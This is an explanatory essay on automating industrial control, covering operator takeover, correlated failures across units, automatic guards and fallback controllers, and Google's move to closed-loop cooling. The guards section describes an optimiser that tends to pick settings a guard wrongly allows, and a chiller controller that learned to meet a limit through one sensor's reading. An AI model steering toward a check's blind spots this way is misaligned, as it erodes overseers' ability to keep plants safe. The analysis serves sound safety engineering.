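Software can also give operators more time. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell's assistant monitors a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine reports that the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. If the alarm came 10 minutes before the hazard, a 12-minute warning would give the operator 22 minutes, enough to meet exida's condition. Automation World reports an overall pilot average of 5 to 10 minutes, which would bring the total to 15 to 20 minutes. Five events are too few for a reliable average, and neither article reports how many warnings were false or how many events the software missed.

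### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The case of the American stockbroker Knight Capital shows how large exposure can become when software acts faster than people can diagnose a fault. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the missed server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to this function when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

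On 1 August the eighth server began processing customers' orders and kept going after they were complete. From 212 orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. It bought and sold more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening. During one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed new orders to activate the old function there too. They were trying to shorten D in the exposure formula but raised N instead.

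Most industrial equipment can't go wrong at this rate, because a valve takes seconds to move and can open only to a fixed limit. But the same failed repair could easily happen in a plant, where an operator who takes over without knowing the cause may switch off the part that still works.

### When automation shortens the delay

Knight's loss is also an argument for more automation. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. By the end, Knight had unintended positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in the first second. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it.

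The same reasoning applies in a plant. If an automatic check stops a wrong action after 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes, 40 units that each act once a minute will take at most 40 wrong actions instead of 1,200. Software can then restore all 40 setpoints almost at once, while an operator who needed a minute for each would take 40 minutes. The check needs a measurement that reveals the error, which it lacks if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller.

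Many industrial errors also develop too slowly for the speed of the software to matter much. The drifting kiln sensor does the same damage whether the controller acts every second or every hour, and testing the boards after each load could reveal the drift. An operator therefore helps least in the fastest failures, where they would act too late, and in the slowest, where an inspector or a laboratory has time to find the fault. An attentive operator helps most when an error takes tens of minutes to become serious and automatic checks can't recognise it.

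### Bainbridge's ironies

In closed-loop mode, an operator often stays in the control room to watch the software and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes this job harder. Designers who think of operators as unreliable automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators.

Part of the difficulty is that operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching an automatic system, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. That person usually takes over after something has gone wrong, when the task needs more skill than normal. If the temperature starts to swing, the operator may not know whether the fault or their own last adjustment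 caused it.

Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations, who now staff control rooms, could not be expected to have the same skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to begin without that preparation.

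Watching continuously is not a realistic substitute. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says people can attend effectively for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

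A company installs software because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", which is too strong when the operator has independent information. Someone who knows that a technician has just miscalibrated the purity analyser can reject the software's result without redoing the optimisation. But Bainbridge's description mostly fits an operator who sees only the software's own inputs and outputs.

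Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. A company that counts lower labour costs as a benefit of closed-loop mode should subtract that spending from the savings.

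### Experiments on the operator who takes over

*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, with a few studies cited in support. Later experiments have tested parts of it, with mixed results.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out the system did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation, but −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to take over. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation, although several experiments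 found no effect.

The trade-off was sharpest between systems that only interpret information and systems that also help to choose the action. Advisory systems can fall on either side of that boundary. Honeywell's early-warning assistant only interprets information, but an optimiser that recommends 10.2 tonnes of steam is helping to choose the action, even if an operator types in the number. Some loss of awareness may therefore begin in advisory mode, before a company removes any operators.

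Most of the experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Software helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system, with varying amounts of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not perform worse, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor basis for predicting what happens in a control room.

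Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve failed while the support software kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation itself fails. The awareness measure tested knowledge of which plant variables were important, not of their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, which might be too few to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. They accept that the size of the effect in real workplaces is still unknown.

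Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different failures. If a pump breaks while the optimiser is working properly, more automation may leave the operator no worse off, or even help. If the optimiser is wrong, the laboratory results are more relevant, and they suggest that an operator who has handed over more of the work will recover less well. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* adds some support for the laboratory findings from a complex simulation in which experts worked at three realistic levels of automation.

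In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had gamers and navigators monitor simulated ships for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The longer wait affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Participants did worse when they supervised three ships instead of one, when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision-support software. This suggests that workload and time pressure can matter more than boredom, at least at first. But the 30-minute wait only just reaches Bainbridge's limit, and many operators work 12-hour shifts.

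None of these experiments measures how skills fade over years of supervision. Bainbridge's argument about that is plausible, but a company would need to test its own operators regularly on a simulator to know how much skill they have lost.

### Twenty units at once

Suppose one operator supervises 20 automated units, and each needs 6 minutes of attention when it returns to manual control. If each unit returns to manual control once a day, all at different times, the work takes two hours a day, and one person per shift seems enough. If all 20 return together, the last waits 19 × 6 = 114 minutes before the operator starts on it, and the average wait is 57 minutes.

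To keep every wait below 10 minutes, the company would need ten operators, each taking two units. Six minutes may be too little time for someone who has not been following the unit. If a single operator needed 15 minutes for each, the low end of Bainbridge's range for getting a feel for a plant, the last unit would wait 4 hours and 45 minutes.

Units are most likely to need help at the same time when a single event, such as a power cut, disrupts them all. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs robotaxis. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that these requests spiked. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long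 enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can act more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

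*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles past road works and found that operators could handle several simultaneous requests, within limits. Participants were more satisfied with two requests at once than with one. However, they were alert and rested, and according to the paper, the limit depends on how long a vehicle can wait and how many missed requests are acceptable.

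A plant therefore needs enough staff for its worst hour, and average workload is a poor guide to how many that is. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* describes a method for checking whether a site has enough people to prevent or respond to hazardous incidents. It treats these incidents as the worst case for staffing and extends the method to automated plants.

The company also has to decide which units the operator handles first. A mixing tank that settles by itself can wait two hours with little harm. A reactor deviation that grows by 10 per cent every 6 minutes will be about six times as large after 114 minutes, so the operator should start with the reactor. Sometimes one unit has to move before another can. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, and staff may have to release such vehicles in a particular order, according to an article from Stanford's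 Center for Internet and Society. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend 6 minutes on a unit that can't restart until the last one in the queue does.

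## Errors shared between units and passed from one to the next

When twenty units need an operator's attention, a single error may be responsible. The units may all run the same faulty model, which can upset them even if they aren't physically connected. Or one unit may have sent bad material or too much heat through pipes to the others, which can happen even if they share no software.

### Fifty units, one model

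Suppose N units each have an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two units have correlation r. If r = 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r = 1, every unit has the same error. The units contribute N·s² to the variance of the total error, and the links between them add N(N − 1)·r·s². The standard deviation of the total is therefore

s √(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

If 50 units each have an error with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of their total error is about 7s when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. A correlation of only 0.1 between units removes much of this cancellation and raises the figure to about 17s. It is about 36s at a correlation of 0.5 and 50s when the errors are identical.

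Correlation between units' errors doesn't change the average error of a unit, or the expected cost of wasted steam if each unit's cost doesn't depend on what the others are doing. It matters when the units share a limit. Suppose 50 distillation columns draw steam from one boiler house that has 5 tonnes an hour to spare, and the error in each column's demand has a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes an hour. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the total error exceeds the spare steam about once in 5,000 decisions. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, this happens 24 per cent of the time, and if the errors are identical, 31 per cent.

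Separate operators make errors less correlated across units. Suppose a shared model sends the same wrong recommendation to 50 units, and each unit has its own operator with an 80% chance of catching it. If the operators judge independently, about 10 units will follow the recommendation, and the number will almost always be between 3 and 18.

If all 50 operators took the same course, which taught them to recognise four out of five errors of this sort, they would all miss the same one in five. The catch rate would still be 0.8 and the average would still be 10 units, but each missed error would affect all 50 units at once, and no operator would have noticed it in time to warn the others.

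Real operators fall between these extremes. They have different experience, and technicians tell them different things, but they share procedures, screens and supervisors. Even crews at different plants can make the same mistake, as happened before Three Mile Island. One operator may also run several units, and that person's blind spots then affect all of them.

### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers have long had the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail one time in 100 when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But a flood or a bad batch of bearings can stop both.

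The beta-factor method, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, divides a component's failures into a share β that hits all similar components together and a share 1 − β that hits one at a time. If q is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the probability that both pumps fail is about 0.0006, six times what it would be if they failed independently, and most of it comes from common causes. Engineers often estimate β from a checklist, with lower values for physical separation, different designs and different maintenance staff. Their estimates for hardware are usually 10 per cent or less.

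The method also shows why a trial may miss a shared error. Suppose 50 units each go wrong once a year on average, and β is 0.1. The company would then see an average of 45 single-unit errors a year and one event a decade in which all 50 units go wrong together. There is about an 82 per cent chance that no such event would occur during a two-year trial.

Choosing β is harder for a learned model than for a pump because it depends on which errors the model tends to make. A wrong coefficient affects every unit that uses it, while a drifting sensor affects only its own unit. The method also assumes that a common cause affects every unit or none, although many real events affect only some.

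### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use either a shared algorithm's ranking or its own, less accurate human evaluator. The paper proves that even when the algorithm works as expected, both firms may prefer it and yet hire worse people, on average, than if both had used their evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator might have spotted somebody whom the algorithm underrated.

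Later findings are mixed. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, while the results for a shared base model depended on how developers adapted it. A company that trains a separate model for each unit on the same plant records may therefore find that the models' errors are less independent than it expected. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market with shared advice, and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

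Industrial units rarely compete for the same thing, as employers do for an applicant, though many batteries may compete for electricity in the same cheap hour. The reassuring result for hiring is also weak evidence about the boiler house, because a hiring market has no shared limit that shuts everything down when the total error gets too large. Power systems do have such limits, and some of the best-documented shared failures happened in those systems.

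### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. One of them, at 11:45, lasted about 42 milliseconds, and solar farms over a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW). NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that the short circuit had not cut off any of the farms. Their inverters had stopped in response to it. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid.)

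About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that calculated a grid frequency below 57 hertz, although the true frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below 59.867. The short circuit had distorted the voltage wave, and these inverters calculated the frequency almost instantly from the distorted wave and tripped within 10 milliseconds. A table in a NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 hertz and below. NERC meant that inverters were allowed to trip at those frequencies, but many manufacturers believed that the inverters had to.

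Another 450 MW or so was lost because some inverters stop supplying current whenever the voltage is more than 10 per cent below normal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly two-thirds of the lost power was back within five minutes, but three plants kept 400 MW off until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to limit output.

According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), investigators collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers. But the frequency error came from a single manufacturer. Sites that their owners consider separate can share a fault through a common supplier. Once the grid operator and the local utility knew what to look for, they counted eleven losses of this general type between August 2016 and May 2017.

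### Trains that needed a technician

At about 16:52 on 9 August 2019, several British generators disconnected at nearly the same time, probably after a lightning strike, and the grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. Most electric trains kept running, but on two related types of Siemens train, Class 700 and Class 717, software shut off the drive within 200 milliseconds of the frequency reaching 49 hertz.

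The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) counts 29 trains that locked out, of which drivers restarted 7 and the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop. The train operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, gave higher figures in an account published with the investigation by National Grid ESO, which then ran Britain's electricity system. Govia reported that about 60 units shut down, of which drivers recovered 27 or 28 and about 30 needed a technician. Only 17 technicians were available at first, and some trains were hard to reach. Full service returned within 24 hours.

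Drivers could restart only the trains with the older software version, which let them clear the lock-out by resetting the train's battery supply. Siemens had removed that option from the newer version because a driver who didn't know why a train had locked out might restore power to a damaged component and make the fault worse.

That precaution suits a fault inside one train, but a low supply frequency reaches every train at once. The Office of Rail and Road found that the designers apparently hadn't given weight to the disruption this could cause. Siemens accepted that a brief drop in frequency should not have required a technician. The newer version had so far been installed on only some trains, so drivers could restart the others.

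### Data centres in Virginia

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line, as they were designed to, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched from the grid to backup power. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of data centres at about 70.

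NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, traces most of the loss to a rule in the data centres' own controls. The controls count voltage disturbances and typically switch the site to backup power at the third one within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off for hours. Grid frequency peaked at only 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, but operators also had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up.

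Each rule made sense on its own. Reconnecting a line restores power quickly if the fault has cleared, and three dips at a data centre are some reason to expect a fourth. The problem arose because many sites used the same count and there were enough attempts to reconnect the line to reach it.

### What carries over to learned models

The inverters, trains and data centres all followed fixed logic that engineers wrote. None used a learned model, and they acted far too quickly for an operator to approve or refuse each action. These events therefore don't show that removing operators causes shared failures, and they don't show how often learned models would fail together.

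These events show that a disturbance lasting a few hundredths of a second can remove more than 1,000 MW from the grid when many units respond to it in the same way. Learned models that share a response could do the same. Recovery time depended heavily on how the units were reset. Inverters that restarted themselves were back in minutes, while data centres that needed a person to reset them took hours. The trains are the closest case to removing an operator, because the new software left the driver unable to correct a lock-out.

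A learned model may produce errors that are less correlated across units than those from a fixed threshold. Fifty copies of a model receive 50 different sets of measurements, and a flaw that affects one unit today may not affect another until that unit's measurements change. But finding the other units at risk could take much longer with a learned model. An engineer who suspects a 57-hertz threshold can search for it in every inverter's settings, while the conditions under which a learned model fails may not appear in any settings file.

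### Following an error downstream

Errors also pass between units that have no software in common. The gain between two units is the ratio of the deviation in the second to the deviation in the first that caused it, and gains multiply along a chain of units.

Suppose a reactor runs too hot and leaves 2 percentage points of extra impurity in its product. A distillation column passes on half of the excess, and a dryer then removes solvent, which concentrates the remaining impurity by a factor of 1.2. The final product has 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 percentage points of excess impurity.

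If well-mixed buffer tanks, each holding ten hours' flow, are added before the column and before the dryer, their effect depends on how long the reactor stays hot.

| Time the reactor runs hot | Peak excess without tanks (percentage points) | Peak excess with two tanks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 hours | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 50 hours | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The tanks dilute the impurity from a one-hour error with so much good material that it hardly matters. If the error lasts two days, the impurity passes through at nearly full strength. Buffer tanks are therefore most useful when a person or an automatic check will stop the error within hours.

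The tanks also make the error harder to detect early. Ten hours after the reactor first runs hot, the final product is only about 0.3 points off, and a laboratory that tests only that product may not notice. An optimiser that keeps the tanks nearly empty to save on stock would let the laboratory detect the error sooner, but would also remove most of the protection the tanks provide.

### A recycle that returns the error amplified

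Many plants send material or heat back to an earlier unit, as the heat exchanger at Texas City did.

Consider a loop of three units. A heat exchanger uses the reactor's hot product to warm the incoming feed, a furnace heats the feed further, and the reaction then gives off heat of its own. One extra degree at the reactor's inlet raises its outlet by 3 degrees. The exchanger passes 40 per cent of that to the feed, and the furnace passes it on unchanged. The gain around the loop is

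3 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.2

If the furnace's model sets the fuel so that the feed leaves 1 degree too hot, the loop returns 1.2 degrees on top of that error, then 2.64 degrees on the next pass. By the tenth pass, the inlet is about 26 degrees too hot. The loop gain of 1.2 acts like the growth factor a for a single unit, so the deviation keeps growing.

A simple controller on the furnace can prevent this. If it cuts the fuel when warmer feed arrives, so that only half the excess gets through, the loop gain drops to 0.6 and the inlet settles 2.5 degrees too hot. But once the fuel valve reaches its minimum opening, the controller can't cut the fuel any further, and the gain goes back to 1.2.

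Testing each unit separately could easily miss the problem, because the exchanger reduces deviations, the furnace leaves them unchanged, and a threefold rise across the reactor may be normal. Engineers have to multiply the gains around the whole loop, including the responses of any models that control the units. An operator who noticed the feed arriving hotter every few minutes might phone a colleague at the reactor, but two optimisers that each treat the other's unit as an outside disturbance don't communicate in this way.

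### Both routes in one morning

Virginia's data centres disconnected again in February 2025, and the grid lost about another 1,500 MW of load. A larger disconnection followed at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest that the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced. The accompanying preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, list losses of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33 and a further 1,099 MW at 07:57:40.

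The first wave of disconnections was large because many data centres had similar settings. According to PJM, that wave raised the voltage across the grid, and the higher voltage made more data centres disconnect. If the high voltage caused all of the second wave, the gain from the first wave to the second was about 0.37. The last two attempts to reconnect the line came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so they may have caused some of it.

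A gain of 0.37 would make each wave smaller than the last, but nobody could rely on the gain staying that low, because sites that tolerate a 9 per cent rise in voltage may all disconnect at 10 per cent. In this case automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down, PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

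### When sharing a model helps

The argument for separate models is weaker when engineers can repair flaws. Suppose a shared model has a flaw that causes each unit to fail at random, about once every 50 months. Among 50 units, the first failure comes after about a month on average. If engineers then correct the model in every unit before the next failure, the other 49 units never fail from that flaw. If the 50 units had separately built models, each with its own flaw, it would take 50 failures and 50 repairs to correct them all.

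This advantage depends on what triggers the flaw. If the trigger is local, such as an unusual feedstock at one site, the error there serves as a warning for the other sites. A change in grid frequency affects every site at once, so none is warned in time. A company deciding whether to share a model between sites should therefore ask which of the model's possible errors have local triggers.

A shared model may also be more accurate, because it can learn from every unit's data. If only the average cost per unit matters, any gain in accuracy helps. If the total matters, as it does for the boiler house, a model that makes identical errors across 50 units needs to be about seven times as accurate as 50 independent models for the total error to vary as little.

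The repair after the Blue Cut fire shows that sharing a correction between units can work well. The inverter manufacturer added a five-second delay before any frequency trip. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) found that the manufacturer had corrected over 97 per cent of its transmission-connected solar inverters in the Californian grid operator's area by 9 October 2017. That day another wildfire caused two short circuits, and no inverter tripped because of a wrong frequency measurement.

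The same two short circuits still removed 682 MW and then 937 MW of solar power. Many inverters tripped on voltage spikes that lasted less than a quarter of one AC cycle. Their owners had copied the voltage limits in NERC's standard into the trip settings, again reading the standard as requiring inverters to trip when it only allowed them to. The repair had fixed one consequence of this misreading without correcting the misreading itself.

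A repair can also introduce a shared fault. The train software that disabled the drivers' reset was meant to remove a safety risk, and it would have stranded more trains if Siemens had finished installing it. Introducing a change one unit at a time limits how many units receive a new fault, but it leaves the old fault in the remaining units for longer.

Warnings spread less easily than repairs because people outside the affected industry may not see that they have the same problem. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, compared the data centres with wind and solar inverters, whose settings had also made them disconnect during minor disturbances. Yet NERC's *Essential Action to Industry*, an alert issued in May 2026, eleven weeks before the July event, reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from data centres and similar loads. It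 listed seven actions for the companies but could not make them mandatory.

In November, PJM (2026) proposed rules that would require large data centres to stay connected through specified disturbances. The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the impact of the July event. Sites could tolerate larger disturbances than the rules require. But if owners copy the minimum into their trip settings, as the owners of solar inverters did, their data centres will again all disconnect at the same point.

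## Limits, checks and fallback controllers

A plant with no operator to approve settings can still stop many wrong ones with guards, which are automatic checks or limits, separate from the model, that an action must pass before it reaches the equipment. Each kind of guard misses some errors, and a badly chosen limit can make many units fail in the same way if they all use it, as happened with the solar inverters.

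### Limits on a setting and its changes

Suppose a reactor should run at 150°C, and a model with a faulty input raises the setpoint by 1 degree every 10 minutes. The plant has an absolute limit, which blocks any setpoint above 180°C, and a step limit, which allows a change of at most 1 degree every 10 minutes. Both limits allow all 24 changes the model makes in the first 4 hours, which bring the setpoint to 174°C.

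A cumulative limit restricts the total movement away from a reference value. With a reference of 150°C and a limit of 5 degrees, the drift stops at 155°C after 50 minutes. If u_k is the setpoint after change k and u_ref is the reference, the two rules are

step limit: |u_k − u_(k−1)| ≤ 1
cumulative limit: |u_k − u_ref| ≤ 5

The step limit compares each setpoint only with the previous one, so it does not account for how far the setpoint has already moved. Any check that examines actions one at a time has this weakness, however thorough it is.

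The table compares how five guards respond to the same drift and to a sudden error, in which the model's requested temperature jumps to 190°C in one step. Each guard is assumed to reduce an excessive request to the maximum it allows.

| Guard | Setpoint after 4 hours of drift | Setpoint just after a request for 190°C |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 180°C | 174°C | 180°C |
| Step limit of 1 degree per 10 minutes | 174°C | 151°C |
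| Hourly limit of 3 degrees | 162°C | 153°C |
| Wait of 30 minutes between changes | 158°C | 190°C |
| Cumulative limit of 5 degrees | 155°C | 155°C |

A waiting time lets the plant respond to one change before the next, but it doesn't limit the size of a change, and it delays corrections too. It can also make each decision harder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that ran the chillers (large refrigeration machines) at two sites. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the software would have needed to forecast whether the others could cope for two hours, while most of its decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. The engineers used fixed rules for that decision instead.

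The cumulative limit does best in the table, but it depends on how the reference is reset. If the software resets the reference to the current setpoint at the start of every 8-hour shift, the limit allows the setpoint to move 15 degrees a day. Requiring a person to reset it prevents this, but the system then needs a person again. The limit also misses back-and-forth movement, which only a limit on total travel would catch. A setpoint that alternates between 150 and 151°C every 10 minutes stays within 1 degree of the reference, yet it travels 24 degrees in 4 hours and may wear out a valve.

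All of these rules restrict the setpoint, not the reactor. If the cooling fails, the reactor can overheat with its setpoint at exactly 150°C.

### Checks on measurements and forecasts

Comparing independent sensors can reveal a false reading that no limit on the setpoint would catch. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't identify which. With three, software can discard the reading that disagrees with the other two. The check misses any error that the sensors share, as at Taum Sauk, and any error within the permitted difference. If two kiln moisture sensors are allowed to differ by up to 1 percentage point, one that drifts by 0.1 points a day can go unnoticed for ten days.

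Forward simulation tests an action on a model of the plant before the real plant receives it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fixed rules, which check, for example, whether a named valve exists and whether the plant can move from its present operating mode to the proposed one. Rules take almost no computation and catch every violation that engineers have written into them, but they don't predict how the plant will respond. For example, a new temperature target may be within its allowed range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open.

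A simulation can catch that, though it takes longer and any error in its equations carries into the result. It also ends at a fixed time, so a 30-minute simulation won't show a tank running dry after two hours. For slow actions, Vyas and colleagues add a check that compares the plant's actual response with the forecast as the action proceeds, which can reveal a faulty simulation before the action is complete.

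A confidence threshold refuses actions whose effects the model can't predict well. The chiller software trained ten neural networks on the same data and used the spread of their forecasts, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is their average forecast for a sensor reading, an action passed only if

μ + σ ≤ limit

If the chilled water limit is 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks' average forecast is 44°F, the action passes when the spread of their forecasts (σ) is 0.5°F but not when it is 1.5°F. This check works best in unfamiliar conditions, where the forecasts tend to differ. But ten networks trained on data from the same biased sensor may all produce nearly the same wrong forecast.

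### Why a guard must be independent of the model

A guard is useful only if it can work correctly when the model is wrong. It needs evidence or reasoning that differs from the model's, and limits that the model can't change. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial control.

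An optimiser is also more likely than random error to pick settings that a guard wrongly allows. Every five minutes, the chiller software considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those it expected to break a limit, and usually chose the remaining one that it expected to use the least energy. If its forecasts wrongly cleared a few harmful combinations, it could well choose one of them, because running close to a limit often saves energy.

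Whether a system stays within a limit can depend on a single sensor. One chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a successful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, but that assumes the pipe's thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm even though the pipe's reading met the limit.

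Even a model trained to avoid bad actions needs a separate guard. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected by a separate step. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller that relied on penalties during training, and it still saved substantial power. Imitation may explain part of this result.

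### Fallback controllers and the safety system

When a guard blocks an action, something else has to run the plant. Keeping the last setting may be enough for a few minutes, but not if the feed has changed. Many systems return control to a conventional controller, such as a PID loop or a set of fixed rules. This deals with a model that crashes, loses its connection or produces impossible values. It doesn't help when both controllers read the same faulty sensor, which is also a weakness of Liveline's fallback. The conventional controller may also have to take over with the plant in a state it was never tuned for.

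The system also needs a rule for when to switch to the fallback. At the two chiller sites, control went back to the building's fixed rules if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. DeepMind and Trane, the building-management company that ran the trials with it, could each switch the software off too, and after a manual switch-off Trane had to turn it back on by hand. Requiring a manual restart after an automatic switch to the fallback prevents a faulty model from repeatedly regaining and losing control.

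The safety instrumented system is the last safeguard. It can prevent an explosion but not off-specification product or a worn valve, and each trip is costly. Every trip also leads to a restart, which is dangerous. The Texas City refinery explosion happened during a restart.

Repeated trips also weaken the protection. Suppose a safety system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once in ten years, the system will fail about once in 1,000 years. If a faulty model pushes the plant to the trip point ten times a year, the system will fail about once in ten years. Engineers calculated the safety margin for rare events, and a company that relies on the system to catch its optimiser's mistakes is using up that margin.

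### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google switched its data centre cooling from advisory to closed-loop mode between 2016 and 2018. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version. Neural networks forecast power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computers, and the system recommended settings to lower it. Two more groups of networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations stayed within operating limits.

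The 40 per cent in the title refers to the cut in cooling energy during a test at a live data centre. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a later paper criticised the claim because it had not been peer-reviewed and others couldn't reproduce it.

The operators prompted the next step by telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asking whether the savings were possible without it. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was now applying its own settings every five minutes, under the operators' supervision. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it was running the cooling at several sites.

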